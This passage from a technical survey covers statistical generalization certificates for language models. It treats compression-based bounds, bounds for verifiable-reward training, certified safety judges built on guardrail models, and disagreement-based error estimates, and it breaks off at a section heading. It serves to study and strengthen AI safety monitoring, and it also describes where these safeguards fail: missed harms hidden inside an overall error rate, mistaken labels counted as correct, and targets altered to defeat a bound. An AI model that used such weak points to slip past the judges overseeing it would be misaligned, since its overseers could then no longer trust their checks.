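Later in 2024, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to count every token as an example. For a fixed model, take the expected loss on the next token, given everything before it, and subtract the loss on the token that actually appeared. The difference averages zero whatever the earlier text was. A sequence with this property, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, is a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to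 it. The same division of $\delta$ by description length then gives

$$\bar R(h) \;\le\; \hat R_S(h) + \hat\Delta\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}, \qquad \bar R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_i(h)\,\big|\,x_{<i}\big],$$

where $m$ is now the number of tokens, $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss on token $i$, $\hat R_S(h)$ is the average loss on the tokens that actually appeared, and $\hat\Delta$ is the root mean square of the loss ranges at the individual tokens.

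With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, they could use model files of many gigabytes. They used versions of Meta's published LLaMA 2 models that other researchers had already rounded to about 2 bits per weight. This required no change to how the models were trained, and the compressed models still write good text. Random guessing has a loss of 14.97 bits per token.

| Compressed model | Limit on loss, bits per token | Limit on next-token error |
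|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion parameters | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |

The largest model has the worst certificate because its file is the largest. At exactly 2 bits per weight, the complexity term adds about 20 points to the error limit for a model with 70 billion parameters and about 6 points for one with 7 billion.

The left side of the inequality is narrower than ordinary risk. It covers only new draws of the next token in contexts already in the sample, so the bound does not apply to a new context, such as a new question to the medicines assistant. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many continuations are possible at most points in a text, especially at the start of a sentence, so a model can't do well by memorizing the ones it saw. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models and found a 97.9 per cent correlation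 with accuracy on other tasks. That correlation was measured on four model sizes and particular tasks, so it cannot extend the theorem to new contexts.

Compression may also remove the knowledge that matters most for safety. Lotfi and colleagues also trained GPT-2 models on two kinds of number sequences, one generated by short formulas and the other random. As the researchers rounded the weights more coarsely, the models' accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the regular ones. Isolated facts, such as which two drugs interact badly, may be lost just as easily. Than and Phan are right to object that a tight bound on a modified model need not apply to the original, even though their own alternative fails. The developer can deploy the compressed model, or use it as a surrogate for the original and measure how often their outputs differ.

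### A bound that uses the variance of the loss

Azuma's inequality, like Hoeffding's, allows for the widest possible swings in the loss. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, replaced it with a version of Freedman's inequality that uses the variation in the data. They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computation. Let $N$ be the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $b$ the bits per parameter after rounding. The complexity per token is

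$$\mathcal{C} = \frac{N}{D}\,b\ln 2 + \frac{1}{D}\ln\frac{|K|}{\delta},$$

where $K$ is a finite grid of values used to tighten the inequality, and the second term is negligible. With logarithms to base $e$, so that losses are in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits), their bound is

$$R_{sq} \;\le\; \hat R_h + \mathcal{C}\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}} + \sqrt{2\mathcal{C}} + (\hat R_q-\hat R_h).$$

Here $\hat R_h$ is the training loss of the original model, $\hat R_q$ is that of the rounded model, and $R_{sq}$ is the expected loss of the rounded and smoothed model. The four terms after $\hat R_h$ have separate sources:

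- $\mathcal{C}\ln V$ is the complexity multiplied by the loss of random guessing.
- $\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal{C}}$ depends on $\Sigma$, a measure of how far the loss on each token departs from what the model itself would predict.
- $\sqrt{2\mathcal{C}}$ is the cost of smoothing.
- $\hat R_q-\hat R_h$ is the training loss added by rounding.

Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens and 3 bits per parameter. They take $\ln V\approx 11$, $\mathcal{C}\approx 1/9$ and $\Sigma\approx 1/10$, and assume that rounding adds 0.1 to the loss. The four terms are about 1.22, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.10, which add up to a gap of 1.8 nats per token, compared with a training loss of around 2. Under Azuma's inequality, the complexity term alone would be at least $11\sqrt{1/18}$, or 2.6 nats.

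The limit of 3.8 nats is far below the 11 nats of random guessing, but it is still loose. A loss of 2 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual next tokens is about 1 in 7, compared with 1 in 45 at 3.8 nats.

They then computed the bound for Pythia, a family of open models with published training data and checkpoints, at 4 bits per parameter and 99 per cent confidence. The family runs from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, but they dropped the largest model because rounding degraded it too much. The bound improved with model size, but most of its value came from the first and third terms, which do not shrink as models grow if the bits per parameter stay the same. The contexts are fixed here too, so the certificate again covers only new continuations of text in the training set.

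### Coding the training run

A file that stores every weight grows with the network even if the network has learned very little. Prequential coding avoids this by transmitting the training data instead of the weights. Sender and receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes each batch of data using the current model's predictions, and both then train on that batch, so the receiver ends up with the data and the trained model. Subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the data with the final model from the total number sent gives an estimate of the information in the model. For Pythia, Finzi and colleagues found that this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. They predicted that it would fall below the size of a file of rounded weights for models of around 20 billion parameters.

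The estimate isn't a true description length, because nobody can reconstruct the model from the difference between two files. Yang and colleagues proved that its expected value bounds a description length when a network fits its training labels almost perfectly. A language model with a training loss of 2 nats is far from meeting that condition.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives a code that does allow reconstruction. The model to be certified generates candidate samples for its own training data, using random numbers that the decoder can reproduce. A second, stronger model selects among them so that the selected samples follow the second model's distribution, and the file records only these choices. Recording each choice takes roughly as many bits as the KL divergence between the two models, so choices add little to the file where the models already agree. Writing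 the file could be prohibitively slow, but calculating its length takes only about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training.

For models trained at the efficient ratio, the code takes about 1 bit per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, this would cut the complexity and smoothing terms of the worked case from 1.7 nats to about 0.65. For billion-parameter models, Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than 4-bit rounding would give even if rounding did not degrade the model. These bounds cover only the model trained on self-generated text, not the stronger one trained on real data.

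### Exact rewards

The bounds discussed so far limit how badly a model predicts text. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) instead bounds how often a model gives correct answers to new prompts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

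The model chooses its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce both right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues separate this randomness from the model with the Gumbel-max trick: adding suitable random noise to each token's score and taking the highest is equivalent to sampling a token from the model. Once the noise is drawn, the answer is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and Hoeffding's inequality applies. For $m$ training prompts, $n$ answers to each and a reward of 0 or 1, the expected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at least the average observed reward minus

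$$\Big(1+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln2+2\ln L(h)+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

They made $L(h)$ small in three stages, starting from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

1. Reinforcement learning trains a teacher with an ordinary LoRA adapter, the set of small matrices added to the base model.
2. A compact student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. (This student is weaker than its teacher, unlike a student trained on weak labels.) Its adapter has only 3,984 adjustable numbers.
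3. Rounding reduces each of those numbers to one of five levels.

The bound depends only on the final model, so the teacher adds nothing to the penalty. The resulting files are all smaller than a kilobyte. Zhu and colleagues estimated the student's accuracy from 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 answers to each, which adds 2.2 points to the penalty. The last column below gives the total at 95 per cent confidence, calculated from their formula.

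| Domain | Training prompts | What the checker requires | File size, bits | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | An answer equivalent to the reference | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | Passing the unit tests | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | An exact match with the reference | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | The same result as the reference query | 7,987 | 6.0 |

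The guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Some of that gain may come from learning the required format, since the checkers for general knowledge and database queries reject answers without the right markers. The guarantee covers the compact student, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the teacher's accuracy. It assumes that the sampling settings, the checker and the distribution of prompts are fixed. Contexts can vary, which makes this guarantee more useful than the token-level bounds.

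However, a developer with an exact checker could more simply hold back 4,096 mathematics prompts, less than 1 per cent of the total, and certify the teacher itself to within 1.9 points at the same confidence. The compression bound shows that the student learned something general from its training prompts, but it is a looser certificate and covers a weaker model.

Both methods also need the checker to be right. These checkers apply fixed rules to known answers, but a program can still pass its unit tests and fail on other inputs. For the medicines assistant, the reviewer would be the checker, so the guarantee would again cover only the reviewer's approval.

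### Why low next-token loss says little about harm

Suppose two language models differ only in how they answer questions about whether two particular drugs are safe to combine. At the decisive word, the first model gives a probability of 99 per cent to the correct warning and 1 per cent to dangerous reassurance, and the second reverses these probabilities. The second model's loss at that word is higher by $\ln 99$, or 4.6 nats. If one token in 100,000 is such a word, the models' average losses differ by 0.000046 nats. The gap in the worked case of Finzi and colleagues is about 40,000 times as large, so nearly the same certificate would cover both models, even though the second gives dangerous advice in 99 per cent of its answers about these drugs.

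Even a much tighter bound would measure how well a model predicts text, not how safe it is. A model achieves the lowest possible loss by reproducing the text people actually write, including bad medical advice in the contexts where people tend to give it. An assistant that refuses to continue such a text has a higher loss. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA 2, which Meta had fine-tuned for dialogue, had worse bounds than the base versions. Their experiment did not separate safety training from the rest of the fine-tuning, but it shows that making a model a better assistant can worsen its bound.

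Each token an assistant generates becomes part of the context for the next, but the token-level bounds cover only contexts from the sampled text. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the step from single tokens to full sequences is not well understood, and suggest that a bound on the quality of generated text might be more relevant.

The loss must measure the harm itself to support a safety claim. Lamb and colleagues therefore apply the description-length bound to a judge's verdicts of "safe" or "unsafe", and count the bits in the judge's compressed adapter file.

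## A certificate for a safety judge

A judge gives one of two verdicts, so 0-1 loss counts exactly the mistakes a developer cares about. Developers also seldom train a judge from scratch. They usually start from a guardrail model, a language model that already flags unsafe prompts or answers, and adapt it to their own rules with a limited set of labelled examples. Lamb and colleagues showed that the adaptation can fit into about 80 bits, which makes their certificates the closest thing yet to a usable safety guarantee. (A workshop at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, had accepted an earlier version, according to Lamb.)

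### From a guardrail model to 80 bits

The method has five steps, and every labelled example serves for both training and certification.

1. Freeze the guardrail model. It belongs to the decoder, so its billions of parameters add nothing to the file.
2. Attach a tiny adapter. Each weight matrix $W_0$ becomes
$$W = W_0 + U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u} v_i P_i\Big)V^\top,$$
where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from a standard factorization of $W_0$, and a stored seed reproduces the random matrices $P_i$. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which all the matrices in a layer share. In the smallest version, $u=1$, each layer has a single adjustable number.
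3. Train the adapter in the ordinary way, then round its numbers. At 2 bits, each one becomes $-s$, 0 or $s$, where $s$ is a scale that the file must also record.
4. Encode the result without further loss, using a general-purpose compressor if that makes the file shorter.
5. Measure the rounded judge's error on the training sample and put it into a PAC-Bayes bound, together with the length of the file.

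Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, saves bits by using one scale for the whole model instead of one per layer. Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter guardrail model, has 32 layers, so its 32 adapter numbers take 64 bits. A separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512 bits, for a total of 576. A single shared scale adds only 16, for a total of 80.

With so few levels, the choice of scale matters. The smallest scale that doesn't cut off the largest number is two thirds of that number's size, and it rounds everything below a third of that size to zero. So Lamb and colleagues also try smaller scales, which cut off a few large numbers but preserve more of the small ones. Across 60 adapters, 2-bit rounding raised empirical risk by an average of 0.065 with this search, compared with 0.125 without it.

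### What 80 bits cost

A short code for the file's length comes first, and for an 80-bit file it takes 11 bits. With 792 labelled examples and 95 per cent confidence, the complexity cost per example is

$$c = \frac{91\ln 2 + \ln\frac{2+\sqrt{2\times 792}}{0.05}}{792} = \frac{63.1+6.7}{792} \approx 0.088 \text{ nats}.$$

The actual files are slightly longer because they also record the random seed, whether the compressor was used, and which of several adapter settings the developer chose. Each extra bit adds a little under 0.001 nats.

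The bound is a variant of Catoni's:

$$R(h) \;\le\; \inf_{t>0}\;\frac{1-e^{-t\hat R_S(h)-c}}{1-e^{-t}}.$$

The bound holds for all values of $t$ at once, so the developer can use the value that gives the tightest bound without adding a correction for the choice. The result is the same as solving $\mathrm{kl}(\hat R_S(h)\|R(h)) \le c$ for $R(h)$, which is the Langford–Seeger inequality with a slightly smaller confidence term.

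Suppose a judge errs on 18 per cent of the 792 examples. With $c=0.088$, the best $t$ is about 1 and the bound certifies an error rate of at most 37 per cent. With 576 bits, $c$ would be 0.53 and the bound would be 68 per cent, which is worse than tossing a coin. Without the single scale, the certificate would be useless at this sample size.

### Five judges and four benchmarks

Lamb and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 at 1 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard at 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. They adapted each judge to four public sets of labelled examples:

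- Egida, which Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, built from dangerous requests, many of them disguised to get past a model's safety training. Ten open models wrote the answers.
- OpenAI Moderation, a set of user prompts with no answers.
- Aegis 2.0, conversations that Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis2.0*, collected at Nvidia.
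- BeaverTails, in which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, paired provocative questions with answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model.

The table gives the range across the five judges under 0-1 loss, after rounding. The certificates hold with 95 per cent confidence.

| Benchmark | Labelled examples | Certified error, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
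|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

LoRA-GT had the tightest certificate in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss, and ordinary LoRA's certificate was always vacuous. Even the smallest LoRA file for the 1-billion-parameter judge is about 810,000 bits. On BeaverTails that amounts to 1.9 nats per example, which gives a limit of over 90 per cent.

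That judge has the loosest LoRA-GT certificates on all four benchmarks. On Egida, its certified error is 39.4 per cent when the developer chooses among nine adapter settings (39.5 with the larger set used for the table), against a test error of 20.4 per cent. On BeaverTails, its certified error is 22.6 per cent and its test error is 21.3 per cent. A larger guardrail model doesn't need a larger file for its weights, so the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has the tightest certificate on three of the benchmarks. For LLaMA 2, the file had to contain the whole model, and the largest version had the worst bound.

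The certified judges are less accurate than the same judges with ordinary LoRA. Lamb and colleagues describe the loss as generally slight, but the certified judges' error rates are 2 to 16 percentage points higher. On Egida, two of the Qwen3Guard judges make about twice as many errors. The comparison slightly favors ordinary LoRA, because its figures come from whichever setting did best on the test set, and Egida's test set has only 196 examples. Still, a developer who wants the most accurate judge would not choose the one with the best certificate.

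### Certifying probabilities

A judge can also report a probability that an answer is unsafe, and a developer may want to send doubtful cases to a person. Lamb and colleagues therefore certify the Brier risk as well. If $p_h$ is the judge's probability of the verdict that the label marks with a 1, and $y$ is the label, the Brier risk is

$$R_{\text{Brier}}(h) = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_h - y)^2\big].$$

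The loss lies between 0 and 1, so the same theorem applies. A judge that always reports 50 per cent has a Brier risk of exactly 0.25, so a certificate above 0.25 is vacuous. All five LoRA-GT certificates on Egida are vacuous, at 0.307 to 0.337, and so is one of the five on OpenAI Moderation. The LoRA-GT certificates on BeaverTails range from 0.129 to 0.160.

The Brier risk is low only if the probabilities are both calibrated and informative. Calibration means that of the answers rated 80 per cent likely to be unsafe, about 80 per cent are unsafe. The mean squared calibration error can't exceed the Brier risk, so the best certificate, 0.129, limits the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency to $\sqrt{0.129}$, or 36 percentage points. This is the first such compression-based guarantee for a language model judge, but it is too weak to justify a particular threshold for calling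 in a person.

### Would held-out labels do better?

Lamb and colleagues compared their PAC-Bayes certificates with held-out bounds after reserving 0.1 to 50 per cent of the training examples. When they reserved few examples, the certificate was tighter on every benchmark, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Reserving about 10 per cent was enough to make the held-out bound tighter than the certificate on those two benchmarks, and about 1 per cent was enough on Aegis. On BeaverTails the two methods stayed within 3 points of each other.

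Ten per cent of Egida is 79 examples. The comparison already accounts for the main disadvantage of holding data out, since the judges with held-out bounds had fewer training examples. PAC-Bayes is therefore the better choice only for a developer who can spare fewer than about 80 labels for a held-out set on Egida, or about 130 on OpenAI Moderation.

The 1-billion-parameter judge made 40 errors on Egida's 196 held-out test examples. The exact binomial formula limits its error rate to 25.7 per cent, compared with 39.5 per cent from PAC-Bayes. The same model trained with ordinary LoRA made 22 errors, and its limit is about 18 per cent even after a correction for picking the best of six settings on the test set. The held-out set thus gives a tighter guarantee for a better judge, but it requires setting aside about a fifth of the labels.

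An unadapted guardrail model needs no held-out split, because the developer fixed the model before seeing any of the sample. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters agreed with their human raters 77.7 per cent of the time. If its error rate is therefore 22.3 per cent, 792 examples would certify an error of at most about 25 per cent, whereas the certificate for its LoRA-GT version is 38.2 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the agreement figure refers to individual raters and leaves out the cases they marked as uncertain. But adaptation clearly has to reduce the error by a lot to improve the guarantee.

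Lamb and colleagues want a bound that helps to explain generalization, but they also use the certificate to choose between adapters. For the 1-billion-parameter judge, the adapters chosen this way had an average test error of 21.7 per cent across the benchmarks, compared with 20.9 per cent for those chosen using a held-out tenth of the data. On Egida, this method selected an adapter with a test error of 20.4 per cent over one with 16.8 per cent, because the less accurate adapter had a shorter description and therefore a better certificate.

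### What the certificate covers

The certificate limits how often the judge will disagree with the labels on new examples from the same source, labelled in the same way. For Egida, annotators voted on each answer, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues report that the raters agreed with one another 75 per cent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues report about 74 per cent for Aegis, where a jury of three language models also labelled the answers in conversations that people had marked unsafe. The theorem treats all these labels as true, so a judge that reproduces a mistaken label counts as correct.

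The source includes the generator, the model whose answers the judge labels. Egida's certificate covers the mixture of ten models, not any one of them individually. Aegis and BeaverTails mostly contain answers from small models released in 2023, so their certificates demonstrate the method but would not cover a current assistant. Lamb and colleagues point out that updating the certificate for a new generator takes only one pass over a new labelled sample. But the judge would then be fixed before that sample was drawn, so the developer could use the held-out bound, which has no complexity term.

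Two further assumptions are hard to check. The first is that the guardrail model was not trained on the certification sample. If it was, the prior depends on the data. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware of any overlap, but the benchmarks are public. Ghosh and colleagues note that Meta trained the Llama Guard models on data it has not released, so nobody outside Meta can rule out overlap.

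The examples must also be independent, and BeaverTails' labels don't fully meet this requirement. Ji and colleagues had several crowdworkers label the same question-answer pair, so the 333,963 labels cover only 99,734 different pairs. Those pairs come from 16,851 prompts, an average of about 20 labels per prompt. If only different prompts counted as independent examples, the sample would be about 20 times smaller and the margin about 4.5 times wider. The 1-billion-parameter judge's limit would then rise from 22.6 per cent to roughly 27 per cent.

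### Missed harms and false alarms

Suppose a developer relies on that judge to block unsafe answers, and that the 22.6 per cent limit is correct. According to Ji and colleagues, 55.4 per cent of the labels in BeaverTails are "unsafe". Of 1,000 new answers from the same source, about 554 would be unsafe and 446 safe, and the certificate allows for an average of up to 226 errors. Those errors could fall in very different places:

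- If they are all missed harms, the judge lets through 41 per cent of the unsafe answers. Users then see 672 answers, of which one in three is unsafe.
- If they are all false alarms, the judge stops every unsafe answer but also blocks 51 per cent of the safe ones.

Both judges would satisfy the same certificate. If $\pi$ is the share of unsafe answers, the risk is a weighted average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate:

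$$R(h) = \pi\,R_{\text{miss}}(h) + (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{alarm}}(h), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_{\text{miss}}(h) \le \frac{R(h)}{\pi}.$$

The second inequality is all that a limit on overall error implies about missed harms, and it becomes weaker as unsafe answers become rarer.

Real judges can have much higher error rates on unsafe prompts than on safe ones. *GrandGuard* (2026) tests safeguards on prompts that pose particular risks to elderly users, about half of them unsafe. Llama Guard 3 classified 63 per cent of the prompts correctly but caught only 36 per cent of the unsafe ones. Its other scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 9 per cent of the safe prompts. OpenAI's moderation model classified 53 per cent of the prompts correctly and caught 6 per cent of the unsafe ones.

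The remedy is to bound the two error rates separately. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) does this for a model that predicts when a robot is about to fail, because a bound on overall misclassification can be insufficient in practice. For tasks with more than two classes, *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) bounds the whole confusion matrix, which records how often a model mistakes each class for another.

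For a judge, the developer can apply the same theorem once to the unsafe examples and once to the safe ones, splitting the allowed probability of failure between them. BeaverTails has about 166,000 unsafe training examples, so the margin for missed harms would be only about a third wider than the margin for overall error. The margin would be much wider on a small benchmark. If half of Egida's 792 examples were unsafe and an 80-bit judge missed 18 per cent of them, the certified upper bound on its miss rate would be 46 per cent.

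## Estimating and bounding error from disagreement between models

Certifying a judge takes correct labels, and the medicines assistant's developer can get only a few hundred. Unlabelled inputs are much easier to get, since the assistant is constantly writing new drafts. With a second model, the developer can use those drafts to measure a disagreement rate, the fraction of inputs on which the two models give different answers.

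On a two-way choice such as "safe" or "dangerous", exactly one of two models that disagree is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their error rates, $d$ the disagreement rate, and $s$ the fraction of inputs on which both are wrong. Then

$$\frac{e_1+e_2}{2} = \frac{d}{2}+s.$$

We can measure $d$ from unlabelled data, but not $s$. If two judges disagree on 10 per cent of drafts, their average error rate is at least 5 per cent, but it could be as high as 95 per cent. Narrowing that range requires an assumption or evidence about shared mistakes. An assumption that usually holds is enough to estimate the error, but certifying a model requires an assumption that holds for that model.

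### Two runs of the same training

Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) found that two networks trained on separate samples disagree on new inputs about as often as each one errs. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, 2021) found that this nearly holds even when both networks train on the same examples and differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of the examples. This makes it practical to estimate error from disagreement, because training the second network requires no extra labels.

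They trained pairs of image networks on three standard datasets, varying the width, depth and other settings. The results below are averages over 100 networks with a common design, ResNet18, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The last column is explained later.

| What differs between the two runs | Test error | Disagreement rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
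| Training data | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of examples | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Two networks that each err on about 34 per cent of images could disagree on anywhere from 0 to about 67 per cent of them, so the close match between disagreement and test error is striking. Disagreement also tracked small differences in test error between settings. But when both networks used the same training data, disagreement usually underestimated the true error, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. The true error was up to about 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

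Jiang and colleagues explain the match through calibration. Imagine training a judge many times, and let $q$ be the fraction of runs that call a particular draft safe. Two runs chosen at random disagree about it with probability $2q(1-q)$. Now take all the drafts with the same $q$. The ensemble, meaning the whole collection of runs, is calibrated if a fraction $q$ of those drafts really are safe. A random run errs with probability $1-q$ on the safe ones and $q$ on the dangerous ones, so its expected error rate is

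$$q(1-q)+(1-q)q = 2q(1-q),$$

the same as the disagreement rate. This is true for every $q$, so it is true overall. Jiang and colleagues call the result the generalization disagreement equality.

For example, if 90 per cent of runs call each draft in a group safe, two runs disagree on 18 per cent of the group. If 90 per cent of those drafts are in fact safe, the error rate is also 18 per cent. If only 70 per cent are safe, the error rate is $0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.9$, or 34 per cent, but the disagreement rate is still 18 per cent.

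With more than two classes, a weaker kind of calibration is enough, because it only has to hold on average over the classes. Let $p_k(x)$ be the fraction of runs that assign input $x$ to class $k$. The class-aggregated calibration error is

$$\mathrm{CACE}=\int_0^1\Big|\sum_k \Pr\big(Y=k,\;p_k(X)=q\big)-q\sum_k \Pr\big(p_k(X)=q\big)\Big|\,dq,$$

and Jiang and colleagues prove that the expected disagreement rate and the expected test error differ by at most this much. In the table, the calibration error is three to four times the actual difference. For the runs that differ only in starting weights, the theorem limits the error to $30.7+9.8$, or 40.5 per cent. The expectation is over training runs, so the theorem doesn't explain why a single pair of networks already gives a good estimate.

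### Why the equality is not a certificate

Measuring the calibration error requires labels from the test distribution, and a developer who has those labels can measure the test error directly. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, therefore call the argument circular. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their final version, though they suggest that it may be safe to assume calibration for inputs like those in training.

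Kirsch and Gal also give a much shorter proof, which makes the circularity easier to see. The two expected rates are

$$\text{disagreement}=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k(X)^2\Big],\qquad \text{error}=1-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k p_k(X)\Pr(Y=k\mid X)\Big].$$

The disagreement rate between an ensemble's models is the error rate we would calculate if the ensemble's probabilities were correct. Assuming that it equals the actual error rate therefore relies on those probabilities implying the correct error rate.

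They then tested whether calibration stays constant, using 25 wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 test images, calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more. The same happened on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source, and calibration was worse there overall. The theorem's limit is therefore loosest where a developer most needs it. Even so, test error rose almost linearly with disagreement and the gap between them levelled off, so the equality held up better than the calibration meant to explain it.

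Jiang and colleagues trained networks on images in one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the equality held approximately in most cases, but it failed when they were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and when they were trained on sketches and tested on photographs. One cannot tell these failures from the successes from the unlabelled images alone.

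Weak labels would undermine the equality even if the inputs did not change. If the reviewer always passes drafts that overlook a particular drug interaction, nearly every assistant trained on those grades will learn to send such drafts. The assistants will then agree on these dangerous drafts, so the estimated error on them will be close to zero.

### A critic that searches for possible errors

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, replace the assumption of calibration with a search for the worst plausible case. They consider a developer with labelled inputs from an old distribution, the source $S$, and unlabelled inputs from a new one, the target $T$. For two models $h$ and $h'$, let $d_S$ and $d_T$ be their disagreement rates on each distribution. The disagreement discrepancy is the increase from source to target:

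$$\Delta(h,h') = d_T(h,h')-d_S(h,h').$$

A model's error rate is its rate of disagreement with the true labelling, $y^*$. So the error on the target is exactly the error on the source plus $\Delta(h,y^*)$. Nobody can compute this last term without target labels, so Rosenfeld and Garg train a critic to take the place of $y^*$. The critic $h'$ learns to agree with $h$ on source inputs and to disagree with it on target inputs as often as possible. They then assume that the true labelling is no worse for $h$ than the critic:

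$$\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h').$$

Under this assumption, with $n_S$ labelled source inputs and $n_T$ unlabelled target inputs kept apart from training, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$R_T(h)\;\le\;\hat R_S(h)+\hat\Delta(h,h')+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_Sn_T}}.$$

With 10,000 inputs of each kind and 99 per cent confidence, the square-root term adds 3.4 percentage points. Some of their target sets had as few as 68 images, which would raise that term to about 19 points.

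The assumption is the reason for "almost" in the paper's title. Rosenfeld and Garg point out that it is equivalent to the bound itself, apart from the sampling terms, so the theorem is only as reliable as the assumption. They argue for it by noting that the true labels were not chosen to make a particular network fail, whereas they train the critic to choose labels that do. The critic is a linear function of the network's internal features or of its final class scores. If no simple labelling that fits the source data would give the network a high error on the target, they consider it more likely that the network does well there than that the true labelling is very complex.

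The tests covered 11 image datasets with many kinds of change between source and target. For ordinary training methods, the bound held in every case when the critic used the internal features, and in 98.9 per cent of cases when it used the class scores. It differed from the true error by an average of 28 points with the features and 15 points with the scores. Four earlier estimation methods were closer, at 7 to 11 points, but understated the error in 70 to 88 per cent of cases. A developer who needs a cautious bound would prefer the one based on the critic.

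The method did worse on networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target inputs look alike internally. On these networks, the bound based on class scores held in only 75 per cent of cases. If a critic achieves a discrepancy of $\Delta$, one can tell source inputs from target inputs with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$ by checking whether the critic agrees with the network. Training that makes the inputs indistinguishable therefore prevents the critic from finding errors, without necessarily removing them.

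A poorly trained critic can also make the bound invalid. Agreement and disagreement change in jumps, so gradient descent requires a smooth replacement for them, called a surrogate. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that earlier surrogates are not Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes. Even with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic's form, a critic that minimizes such a surrogate perfectly can still fail to maximize the discrepancy.

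The problem comes from how the loss rewards disagreement. Let the critic's scores for $K$ classes be $s_1,\dots,s_K$, and let $y$ be the network's answer. Rosenfeld and Garg's loss on target inputs is

$$\ln\Big(1+\exp\Big(s_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\ne y}s_c\Big)\Big),$$

which compares $s_y$ with the average of the other scores. But the critic disagrees as soon as any one score exceeds $s_y$. With ten classes, the critic that minimizes the combined loss agrees with the network on inputs that are between 56 and 100 per cent as common in the source as in the target. The discrepancy would be larger if it disagreed on all of them, since each is more common in the target. The resulting limit on error is too low, and so looks deceptively tight.

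Marchant and colleagues propose $-\ln(1-\sigma_y)$ instead, where $\sigma_y$ is the probability that the critic gives to the network's answer, and prove that it is consistent. The new loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80 per cent of 130 combinations of model and shift. When the researchers altered half of the target images to defeat the bound, the new loss did so every time. But the bounds from both losses still failed more often than the guarantee allowed when $\delta$ was small. A better loss brings the critic closer to the worst case within its class, but does not guarantee that the true labelling is no worse than that.

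### Certificates through a surrogate

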